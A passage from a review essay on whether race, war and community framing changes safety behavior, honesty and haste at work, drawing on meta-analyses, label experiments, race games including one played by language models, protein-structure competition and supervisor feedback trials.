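Individual experiments will always disagree, so the better guide is a meta-analysis, which pools many of them. The two small correlations in the previous section came from work of this kind. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard reported the first, r = 0.07, in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* (2002). They also checked what metaphors do for the speaker. Speakers who used them seemed a little more dynamic (r = 0.06) but no more competent and no better in character. The second meta-analysis, by Van Stee, used studies from 2001 to 2015 and found r = 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.12. (That figure returns later as a basis for working out how many people a trial would need.)

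Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found an overall effect of d = 0.11. They separated two kinds of study that most researchers had grouped together. Studies that changed metaphorical words, such as "battle" or "under fire", had an effect of d = 0.04, while studies that changed the idea that organized the message had an effect of d = 0.22. For example, a news report can treat an election as a race by covering who is ahead in the polls, even if it uses no racing words.

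The table puts these results on one scale. The last column shows how many of 100 random pairs, like those in the earlier example of the engineers, have the person who read the metaphor scoring further in the direction it suggests.

| Comparison | d | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor or literal language, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* | 0.14 | 54 |
| Metaphor or literal language, Van Stee | 0.18 | 55 |
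| Political messages, changed words, Brugman and colleagues | 0.04 | 51 |
| Political messages, changed organizing idea, Brugman and colleagues | 0.22 | 56 |
| Battle or other description, difficulty of treatment, Hauser and Schwarz | 0.23 | 56 |
| Battle or journey, fatalism, Hauser and Schwarz | 0.34 | 59 |

The vaccine company's count of days frames the work as a race through an idea rather than a word, and framing through ideas is the stronger kind. This adds to the earlier doubts about banning the word "race".

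But the stronger sort of framing is also harder to interpret, because it changes which facts people receive. A report about who is ahead in the polls gives readers different facts from a report about tax policy, so some of the 0.22 may come from the information and not from the metaphor. The count of days also tells staff something about the rival. The 0.04, which is close to zero, is the cleaner estimate of what metaphorical wording does alone.

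Even these numbers may be too high. Brugman and colleagues found an average d of 0.13 in journal articles but only 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and other outlets. The gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if journals preferred striking findings. Their other checks for missing studies had mixed results.

A metaphor can have a larger effect when the choices people are given repeat it. In an experiment described in the 2024 review by Flusberg and colleagues, participants read about deadlock in the US Congress as either political theater or a battle, then chose between two remedies. They favored the remedy that fitted their metaphor by 7.8 percent when the options used plain language and by 13.4 percent when the options continued the metaphor ("Bring a truce to the war"), although some may just have picked the option that sounded like the text. Similarly, race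 talk that has spread from a laboratory director's speeches into schedules and review forms might have more effect than a single speech. Strong language can also backfire. In another study from the review, a message about "a plague of immigrants" made readers more favorable to immigration.

### From readers to research staff

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public reading about somebody else's problem. Research staff know far more about their own work than a typical reader knows about crime policy, and the earlier example of basketball fans suggests that knowledge weakens a frame. On the other hand, a news article doesn't decide anyone's promotion, and a director's words could matter more because she does. The meta-analyses can't settle which difference wins. (The experiments on violent rhetoric from chief executives, in the next section, at least involve a boss.)

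The participants also read one short text, usually once, and answered questions within minutes, whereas laboratory staff may hear the same frame every week for years. Repetition could strengthen the frame's effect, or people could stop noticing it. A single reading also makes a null result ambiguous, because the text may have been too brief to change anyone's mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on whether humanlike descriptions of AI alter people's views of it, addresses this problem by giving some participants openly risk-focused material instead, which tests whether one reading session can shift opinions at all. Studies of race and war metaphors could use the same check.

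The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of data on behavior. Brugman and colleagues classified 193 outcomes from their 91 studies, and none was actual political behavior. The effect was largest on beliefs (d = 0.29) and smaller on attitudes (d = 0.10). They found no reliable effect on intentions, the outcome closest to action, though only ten studies measured them. The climate experiment also measured an intention, willingness to save energy, and did not track participants' actual energy use.

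*Effects of Battle and Journey Metaphors on Charitable Donations for Cancer Patients* examined actual giving on more than 5,000 GoFundMe fundraising pages. Battle metaphors and journey metaphors were each associated with better fundraising results. But the researchers did not assign the metaphors, and people who write vivid appeals may also have more generous friends. The similar result for two such different metaphors suggests that vivid writing mattered more than the choice of metaphor.

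None of these experiments measured secrecy. Participants in the climate, cancer and crime studies had no information to hide or share, so the results are not evidence for or against the claim that race or war talk makes researchers guard their results. The experiments included one indirect measure of raising concerns, the imagined visit to the doctor, which showed no difference between the battle and journey metaphors.

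## Experiments on messages and labels in work-like tasks

The test engineer has a boss, colleagues and something to lose, unlike someone who reads a news article about crime. Several experiments recreate part of her situation by asking participants to imagine a job, paying them to play a game with a partner, or hiring them for a small piece of real work.

### When a chief executive declares war

In *Them's Fightin' Words* (2015), Gubler, Kalmoe and Wood asked people to imagine that they worked in sales and read a message from a chief executive. BYU News' *CEOs who use violent rhetoric cut themselves off at the knees* gives the wording. In the violent version, the executive was "declaring war on the competition" and wanted the sales staff to "fight for every customer" and "win this battle". The neutral version replaced "war", "fight" and "battle" with "all-out effort", "compete" and "competition".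 Both versions promised the ten best sellers a trip to Hawaii. Some participants were told that the executive ran their own company, and others that the executive ran a rival.

Participants then said how willing they would be to post fake negative reviews of a competitor's product. Violent language from the rival's chief executive made them more willing, while violent language from their own chief executive made them less willing.

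In a second experiment, the company did not allow sales to anyone with a credit score below 600, and participants had to decide what to do about a customer who fell short. They first read an email that called sales calls either "a battle" or "challenging", according to an article republished by WFA, an advertisers' association. Pacific Standard's *How a CEO's Fiery Battle Speeches Can Shape Ethical Behavior* reports that people who got the "battle" email from their own supervisor were more likely to follow the rule.

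Skipping a repeat test is more like breaking the credit rule than posting fake reviews, because in both cases the employer wrote the rule to protect itself. If the result carried over, the director's war speech would make the engineer a little more careful. That would fit the idea that war talk encourages a prevention focus, but not the prediction that a grand purpose makes people careless about rules.

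In 37signals' podcast episode *Happy Pacifists*, David Wood suggests that the same words have opposite effects because people feel justified in hitting back when someone else attacks first, but become more sensitive to right and wrong when their own side starts the fight. This fits the finding that participants who cheated more after a rival's violent message rated their choices as no less ethical than other participants rated theirs, although ethical fading would predict the same thing. Joshua Gubler adds that metaphors work below the level of awareness, where people are less likely to apply their standards. His explanation is close to priming, which the "beast" and "virus" experiments gave some reason to doubt.

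There is also a simpler explanation for the rival's effect. Employees who hear that a rival has declared war might post fake reviews because they expect the rival's staff to post some about them. Their own chief executive's speech gives them no such warning. This wouldn't explain why that speech made people more honest, though they may have done so because they disliked the chief executive.

Gubler says in the podcast that the rival's language raised willingness to cheat "pretty dramatically", but the two experiments had only 269 participants between them. CFA Institute's *Them's Fightin' Words* (2016), a summary for investment professionals, reports that the first experiment surveyed 129 employed Americans, who earned 50 cents for ten minutes. If they were evenly divided among the four combinations of speaker and wording, each group had about 32 people. With two groups of that size, a comparison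 has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is about d = 0.7 or larger. The meta-analyses in the previous section put typical metaphor effects at 0.2 or less. Small studies that do find a reliable effect tend to overestimate its size. In addition, no participant in either experiment actually posted a review or made a sale.

If the rival's effect is real, it matters most for speeches that people outside the organization can hear. The researchers told Pacific Standard that violent language could benefit ethics if it was likely to stay inside the firm, but that the choice was less clear if competitors would hear it too. A director's war speech could then make another laboratory's staff less scrupulous, and so help create a contest between the two, before either had changed a deadline or a budget.

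### One game with two names

The best-known experiments on labels use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a game called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", with the same rules and payoffs. The cooperation rate was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to a review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). An account of an early version of the work described cooperation as more than twice as common under that name. Peers had picked the students as likely cooperators or defectors, but these reputations did not predict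 whether they cooperated.

The name also mattered in a second experiment, with 40 Israeli pilot trainees. The trainees expected more cooperation from each other under the Community name, but their flight instructors did not foresee a difference. A laboratory director might likewise underestimate how much a label affects the people who work under it, although 40 trainees is a small sample.

Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson, Johanna Mollerstrom and Sara Munkhammar (2012) tried to find out whether the game's name made players want to cooperate or made them expect their partners to cooperate. Mollerstrom includes the experiments in her doctoral thesis. Economics students in Stockholm played once, for real money, in a game called either the "Stock Market Game" or the "Community Game". The table shows what a player earned in Swedish kronor (about 7.5 to the dollar).

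| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 5 |
| Defect | 80 | 20 |

When the game had the Stock Market name, 26.4 percent of students cooperated, compared with 44.9 percent when it had the Community name. A player who cares only about money should always defect, because defecting gains her 30 kronor if her partner cooperates and 15 if he doesn't.

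Suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner would make a player feel as guilty as if she had lost 60 kronor. Defecting is then worth 20 kronor to her whether her partner cooperates (80 − 60) or defects. If p is the chance that her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 50p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 45p, which is more than 20 when p is above one third. If she expects her partner to cooperate 26.4 percent of the time, the actual rate under the Stock Market name, cooperating is worth 16.9 kronor and she should defect. At 44.9 percent, it is worth 25.2 kronor and she should cooperate. The name changes her choice by changing what she expects her partner to do, while her capacity for guilt stays the same.

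When two such players meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither player would want to switch alone. Each has to guess what the other will do, and the name gives them a shared hint, which economists call a coordination device. On this account, a label affects behavior because other people have seen it too and may act on it.

The researchers tested this in three ways. First, they had a computer choose for the partner, who knew nothing about the game, and cooperate as often as real players had under the same name. The effect of the name almost vanished, with 26.8 percent of players cooperating under the Stock Market name and 28.7 percent under the Community name. Next, they let the powerless partner watch, in case players had cooperated to look good. The name still made no reliable difference.

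Simple guilt doesn't easily explain the computer result, because a cooperative partner earns just as little from being exploited whether a person or a computer made his choice. Mollerstrom and her colleagues prefer a version of the guilt explanation in which people are generous only toward partners they don't believe to be selfish, since a partner who had no choice hasn't shown that he is unselfish.

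In the third test, one student moved first and the other decided how to respond to each possible move, so the second player didn't have to guess what the first would do. If the Community name created a desire to cooperate, second players should have returned cooperation more often under that name, but the rates were nearly identical. The researchers concluded that the name had changed beliefs rather than preferences.

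That conclusion is probably right, but the third test is weaker evidence for it than it looks. With 272 students, there were about 68 second players for each name, and a comparison of that size has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. The students all attended the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had made a difference of only 14 points in the original game, so a real effect on preferences could have gone unnoticed.

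*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* found the opposite effect, with players contributing more under the Wall Street name than under the Community name. Beliefs explained the effect of the name in this study too. If a name works by suggesting what other people will do, it can suggest different things to different groups.

Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe an experiment that other researchers ran in Switzerland and Germany. Calling it a "community experiment" raised contributions among the Swiss and lowered them among the Germans, probably because the German word for community, *Gemeinschaft*, has good associations in Switzerland and bad ones in Germany.

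Eriksson and Strimling also described an unlabeled game, in which four people each decide how much of 100 units to put into a common pot, and asked participants how much they would give. Participants who later said the game reminded them of teamwork had offered 55.9 units on average, compared with 44.7 among the rest. In a separate study, people who read about "The Teamwork Game" offered 56.9 units and people who read about "The Paying Taxes Game" offered 40.7. So a label may mainly prompt one of the comparisons that people would otherwise make on their own. If an engineer already thinks of her project as a race, a director's speech calling it one may have little effect on her.

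The effect of a name is also less reliable than the famous results suggest. The 2023 review lists eleven label experiments. One with 204 players found 10.7 points more cooperation under a Community name than under a Stock Exchange name, and another with 93 players found almost no difference. A third, with 52 players, found 8.9 points less cooperation under a Community name than under the name "Banker". None of the experiments that compared a name with a neutral description found a statistically significant effect. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women were highly sensitive to the name and men were not, but differences between subgroups often fail to replicate.

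Most label experiments involve a single decision, whereas colleagues in a laboratory deal with each other for years. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also presents a new experiment, with 188 people in Zurich, that included ten rounds of a pot game. In each round, players received 20 points and could put any number of them into a pot that the group would share. The game's name made no reliable difference in the first round. Over all ten rounds, players gave an average of 11.2 points per round in the "Community Game", 8.3 in the version called "Game", and 7.4 in the "Wall Street Game". Contributions in the "Wall Street Game" fell by more than half as the rounds went on.

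Much of the difference came from people who had earlier shown that they cared about others' earnings. Under the Community name, their contributions fell from 76 percent of their points in the first round to 67 percent in the last, while under the Wall Street name, similar people's contributions fell from 49 percent to 29 percent. A label that barely affects the first week of a project might therefore matter more by the tenth. But each name was used in only two sessions, and players in a session reacted to each other, so a few stingy people could have lowered everyone's contributions.

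The engineer similarly has to judge whether other teams will repeat their own doubtful tests. If they won't, she could lose nine days and still end up with an unsafe device. A race speech to the whole staff may make her expect less care from the others, even if she knows her own deadline and bonus exactly. The director could counter this by showing everyone how many tests each team has repeated. Nobody has tried this in a label experiment. None of these games had a prize for finishing first, unlike those in the next section.

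### Inspiring leaders and safety initiative

Leaders can change whether staff pay more attention to possible gains or to possible mistakes. Kark, Katz-Navon and Delegach (2015) compared two leadership styles in *The dual effects of leading for safety*. Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision and appeal to their values, while active transactional leaders set clear expectations and watch for errors. The researchers ran an experiment with 107 people, an online study with 99, and a field study with 798 employees and 49 managers.

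The researchers separated two kinds of safety behavior. Safety initiative, which overlaps with voice (speaking up at work), means doing more than the rules require, such as proposing a safer procedure. Safety compliance means following the rules. Transformational leadership was associated with more safety initiative, and the results suggested that it worked by encouraging a promotion focus. Active transactional leadership was associated with a stronger prevention focus in all three studies. The researchers expected prevention focus to increase compliance, but it did so only in the experiment, not in the online or field study.

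This complicates the earlier result from the helicopter simulator, where students with more promotion focus were less safe on the complex mission. Wallace and colleagues measured how safely people did a difficult task, whereas safety initiative means trying to make the work safer. The same engineer could propose a better alarm and skip a repeat test. A speech about exploration might encourage both, and a director who counted only suggestions would think the speech had worked.

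The compliance result also matters for the test engineer, since repeating a doubtful test is usually a matter of following procedure. A leader who makes staff watch for mistakes may not get them to follow the rules once they are back in an ordinary workplace, where habits, equipment and deadlines also matter. Leadership style covers far more than how someone describes the mission, so even the positive result says little about a single speech. (A later section covers trials that changed supervisors' daily messages about safety.)

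### Good causes and misconduct

Leaders often describe the work as good for the world, whether they call it a race, a war or an exploration. That could make staff more conscientious, but it could also lead to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse afterward. Moral licensing differs from ethical fading because the person may know she is breaking a rule but feel she has earned an exception.

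In an experiment reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 online workers, who did not know they were in a study, to transcribe images. The workers received part of their pay in advance and could easily cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some workers read that the company would donate to UNICEF's education programs. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, this message raised the number of cheaters by 20 percent overall, and by 30 percent when it presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf.

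The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports a 24 percent increase in cheating among more than 1,500 workers. These increases are relative, so if 20 of every 100 workers would have cheated anyway, a 24 percent increase would bring the number to about 25.

List and Momeni also ran a version in which the company redirected part of the workers' wages to good works. Cheating rose by 25 percent when the company redirected 5 percent of the wage, and by 53 percent when it redirected 29 percent. This is weaker evidence for moral licensing, because the workers' incentives changed along with the message. People may cheat more simply because they resent paying for their employer's generosity.

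Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, also point out that the main results in List and Momeni's 2017 working paper were statistically significant only when the message said that the donation was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project".

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite effect in their experiment. They hired online workers to make market research calls and report the results. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned all the phone numbers and could compare every report with what had happened. Those who had read about the employer's good works misreported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honor code reduced misreporting by 0.54 calls, and doing both added little. Neither made workers less likely to claim unearned bonuses.

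The findings probably differ because of who got the credit. Burbano and Chiles first surveyed about 200 full-time employees, who felt worse about lying to an employer they believed was doing good but did not feel that they were doing good themselves. The "on behalf of" wording gave workers a share of the credit. A director who tells her staff that they are personally saving lives would also be giving them credit, while one who says that the laboratory gives its instruments to poor hospitals would be closer to Burbano and Chiles. But the significant result depends on one phrase, so this distinction needs testing before anyone relies on it.

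Both experiments were about a good deed separate from the job, whereas a research mission is about the work itself. In a closer case described in Chicago Booth Review, John List and two colleagues set up a data company and told some people who asked about jobs that the work would help underprivileged children. This raised interest in the job by 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for raising pay from $11 to $15 an hour, and the people hired this way worked faster. They may have worked faster partly because the message attracted different people, so a laboratory that gave the same message to its existing staff might see a smaller change.

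## Evidence on real races and rivals

Real competition gives people a reason to hurry, whatever they call it. If competition alone accounts for most of the haste in contested work, the word "race" can explain little of it. Researchers have measured the effects of competition in an online game, in biology and in sport, usually without varying the description of the contest.

### A race game played for money

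In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and had each person play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Players also earned a few units each round, with each unit worth 2 pence.

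| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player with the most steps then won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all her earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on her group.

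Suppose Ana and Ben play with a 60 percent cap and the game ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's steps so far | Ben's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 |

Ben keeps the 6.6 units he earned from the rounds. Ana has 8.4 units from the rounds plus the 100-unit prize, but she chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so her chance of a setback is 3/5 × 60 percent, or 36 percent. Her expected total is 108.4 × 0.64, or 69.4 units. If she had chosen Safe in round five, the two would have tied at six steps, and her expected total would have been only 43.3 units. She had a good reason to choose Unsafe given the payoffs, and she would have had the same reason if the instructions had called the game a project.

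Both players can still end up worse off this way. With a 90 percent cap, two players who stay Safe for nine rounds (the expected length) earn 59 units each for certain, while two who always choose Unsafe earn 6.8 each on average.

The main analysis covers 338 participants, who chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time after the first round. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, but participants chose it about 56 percent of the time under both. They also expected a person's choices in an earlier gambling task to predict Unsafe play, which they did not. A group with a 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may not be the only reason, because 69 percent of that group came from South Africa,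 compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap.

The other findings are exploratory and need confirming in a new study. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. If 50 of 100 people would choose Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, about 70 would after an Unsafe move.

The evidence for the finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step she was ahead. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe herself, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a different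 method in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In their model, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 percent.

The experiment doesn't test the effect of the race wording or of having a rival, because every participant had a rival and read that they were in a "technological race" for "technological supremacy".

The wording may still have affected the results. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled four simple strategies, and under the 90 percent cap the only stable one was to start Safe and then copy the rival. Two players who did this would never choose Unsafe, but the real participants chose it more than half the time. Talk of supremacy may have encouraged them, or they may have misunderstood the rules or cared little about a £2 prize. A second experiment with the same payoffs and a plainer description could help separate these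 explanations.

The participants also saw every move their rival made. A test engineer at a real laboratory almost never sees whether a rival laboratory is repeating its doubtful tests. If people mainly respond to a rival's shortcuts, she has to rely on her beliefs about those shortcuts, and many of those beliefs may come from her director.

### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues mainly studied large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same game with eight different stories. It never chose Unsafe in the technology story, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others.

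This is poor evidence that stories matter, even for language models. The model failed a comprehension check, working out the new state of the game correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. The stories also made a difference only when the letter P, rather than Q, stood for Safe.

Pham and colleagues also gave models a persona, a short description of the company's executive. Moving from the most cautious persona to the most daring one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But such a persona is closer to an instruction than to a frame. Two other personas are closer to the contrast between war talk and cooperative talk. One executive believes rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and the other believes they gain only at each other's expense. The paper describes these two personas but reports no results for them.

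### Scientists racing to publish

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein compete to publish it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this competition affects their work, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure, along with scores for the structure's technical quality, such as how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein analyzed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

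They couldn't observe how much each team worried about competitors, so they used facts known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile on this measure) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Two teams were about 60 percent more likely to end up in a close contest over a promising protein. Scientists finished the structures of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

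Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the protein, which predicts difficulty, in case promising proteins are harder to work out. The quality gap shrank by only a tenth. It also remained, at about 0.5 standard deviations, when they compared projects run by the same lead scientist, so it isn't just due to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition, which they estimate made scientists finish promising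 proteins more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of the structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

That drop in quality is larger than the average effects in the meta-analyses of metaphor. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but a real competitor seems to matter more than a change of wording.

But the structural genomics groups also had a different mission. One of them, the Structural Genomics Consortium, describes itself as "less influenced by personal, institutional or commercial gain". Its scientists may have been more careful because they had little to gain from working fast, because of how the consortium described the work, or because it attracted careful people.

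Hill and Stein's survey experiment avoids that problem. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. In the scenario, some were fairly confident that nobody else was working on something similar, and others were fairly confident that another team was. Biologists without a competitor expected to take 17 months to finish, and those with one expected 11.

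The biologists also said which of six checks they would do before submitting the paper. Those with a competitor scored 3.4 percent lower on these checks. The drop was 5 to 10 percent for the two most substantial checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields gave similar results.

Oddly, the planned time fell by a third while the planned checks barely changed. Scientists may intend to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which would leave time for the nine-day repeat test. They may also have been reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks. Only about one in ten of the biologists who received the survey completed it, and the project it described was imaginary.

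The scenarios changed only what the scientists believed about a competitor, without mentioning a race, and the scientists' plans shifted by six months. This fits the account in which words affect behavior by changing beliefs about incentives.

Leaders who describe research as a race can also exaggerate the penalty for finishing second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race to publish a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Winners got more attention, but not all of it. A director who told these teams that only finishing first counts would be wrong, and might lead them to rush their work.

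Low quality isn't the same as danger, because an engineer who skips a test on a dangerous device may not get a second attempt. With the proteins, later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by working out the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Hill and Stein cite earlier work that used structural biology as an example of scientists deliberately delaying the release of their data. Since 1999, most journals have required authors to deposit their data by the time they publish, which changed what scientists had to share while the competition continued. Neither the archive nor the survey covers whether scientists voiced concerns, such as a junior scientist's doubts about a rushed structure.

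### Rivals and ordinary competitors

Rivalry usually grows out of a shared history, so two laboratories can compete for the same prize without feeling it. In *Whatever it takes to win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) compared behavior toward rivals and other competitors in experiments and a study of existing records. Rivalry was associated with more unsportsmanlike behavior, deception and willingness to use unethical negotiation tactics.

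Entrepreneur's *3 Ways to Use a Rivalry to Increase Your Business Performance* describes an experiment in which every participant won two of four contests. Half of them faced the same opponent each time and won or lost narrowly, which encouraged a feeling of rivalry. They later scored higher on a scale of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, even though no money was at stake. Gavin Kilduff also found that referees in Italian soccer gave more yellow and red cards when the two teams came from the same city. But the players may have had more at stake in those matches, and stricter referees could produce the same pattern.

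Rivalry appears to increase risk-taking too. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018), by Kilduff, To and colleagues, found that people took more risks against rivals, both in existing records and in a laboratory experiment. The researchers traced this to physical arousal and a stronger promotion focus, which suggests that a race makes people eager for gains rather than wary of losses, at least when the opponent is an old rival. The paper also considered the opposite prediction, implied by the threat-rigidity theory of Staw and colleagues, that people who see a rival as a threat might fall back on cautious and familiar strategies.

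Rivalry also has benefits. In *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry* (strategy+business), Kilduff reports that runners were about 5 seconds per kilometer faster when racing a rival. He also describes a study in which people spent a few minutes thinking about a personal rival and then showed more motivation and persistence on another task.

That last result is the best evidence here that talk alone could change behavior, since thinking about a rival doesn't change anyone's deadline or pay. But it concerned effort rather than safety, and the participants thought about rivals they already had. A speech about a company an engineer has never dealt with might have much less effect. Still, a director can influence how her staff see a competing laboratory by recalling every prize it took from them or by mentioning the people there who are working on the same problem. The rivalry research suggests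 that recalling the lost prizes would lead to faster work, more risk-taking and more deception.

### Racing without race talk

A dangerous race could also develop among companies whose leaders understand the danger and never call it a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. With more firms in the market, a larger share of the resources goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model can't show how real companies behave, but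 it does show that incentives alone can produce a race. What firms say still matters, because a firm's commitment to go more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, but only if they believe it.

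## Field trials and records from working organizations

A few researchers have, for weeks at a time, changed how managers talk to their staff and measured the effects. They changed everyday remarks about safety, deadlines and personal needs rather than speeches about the mission. Others have compared projects, hospitals and companies whose leaders already differed. Those comparisons cover more serious outcomes, such as injuries, but other explanations are harder to rule out.

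### What supervisors say every day

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a trial at a factory that built sections of large metal structures. The factory had 364 production workers in 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. Thirteen supervisors, chosen at random, got feedback on how they talked to their teams. The other 13 got none until the trial was over.

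The feedback came from the workers. Students phoned seven to nine in each team at random times of the working day and asked about their latest conversation with the supervisor. The workers rated from 1 to 3 how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to the supervisor. *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* (Zohar, 2014), a set of conference slides, gives "Take a break if you're tired" as a safety message and "This job must be completed on time" as a speed message.

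Supervisors in the feedback group had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. They saw a bar chart of their team's ratings and set themselves a target for each of the three subjects. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training and gave no advice on what to say. The program lasted 12 weeks. Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before and after it. Two outside inspectors, who did not know which teams were in which group, scored each team's protection against hazards.

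| Measure (scale) | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety messages (1–3) | 1.84, 2.78 | 1.68, 1.89 |
| Speed messages (1–3) | 2.27, 1.41 | 2.38, 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 |
| Safety behavior, self-rated (1–5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 |
| Inspectors' score (1–10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 |

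For both kinds of message, "before" means before the first session and "after" means before the second. One conversation over a bar chart was therefore enough to change how the supervisors talked, at least according to their workers.

Safety climate improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more in the feedback group than in the control group. Self-rated behavior improved by only about 0.3 more, because the control group improved too. Zohar and Polachek suspect that the phone calls made workers in the control group think about safety. The inspectors' scores are the strongest evidence that something changed on the factory floor, since the inspectors had no reason to favor either group.

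But the supervisors may have changed more than their words. Zohar and Polachek wanted them to discuss safety and output together, for example by naming the safety rule that mattered most for the day's rush job instead of adding "and work safely" at the end. After the first session, workers thought their supervisors cared much more about safety but also much less about speed, and they later reported a lighter workload. If a supervisor talked less about the timetable because he was also enforcing it less, the workers had more time to be careful, which would be a change in the incentive structure. The researchers did not measure output, so it is unknown whether production fell.

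Zohar and Polachek's explanation is close to the account in which words change what staff believe the incentives are. Every company says that safety comes first, so workers watch what a supervisor favors when safety and speed conflict, and adjust. They therefore argue that a new message has to come up in routine conversation, not just on formal occasions. On this view, a laboratory director's speech would matter less to the test engineer than whether her manager starts each morning by asking about the schedule.

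The trial has some flaws. One supervisor in the feedback group declined to take part because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it with another. The published averages for teamwork messages go as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1, so these figures must contain an error. A follow-up planned for a year later never took place because the company changed owners.

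*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports an earlier trial that gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they had dealt with their workers about safety. These contacts became more frequent, while they stayed the same in the control groups. Minor injuries fell, earplug use and safety climate improved, and the gains lasted. However, the supervisors' own bosses saw the same weekly figures and used them to make safety an explicit performance goal, so the supervisors had a new incentive as well as a new way of talking. The later trial kept each supervisor's results private, which makes it the better test of the effect of talk, although those supervisors also knew that senior management supported the project.

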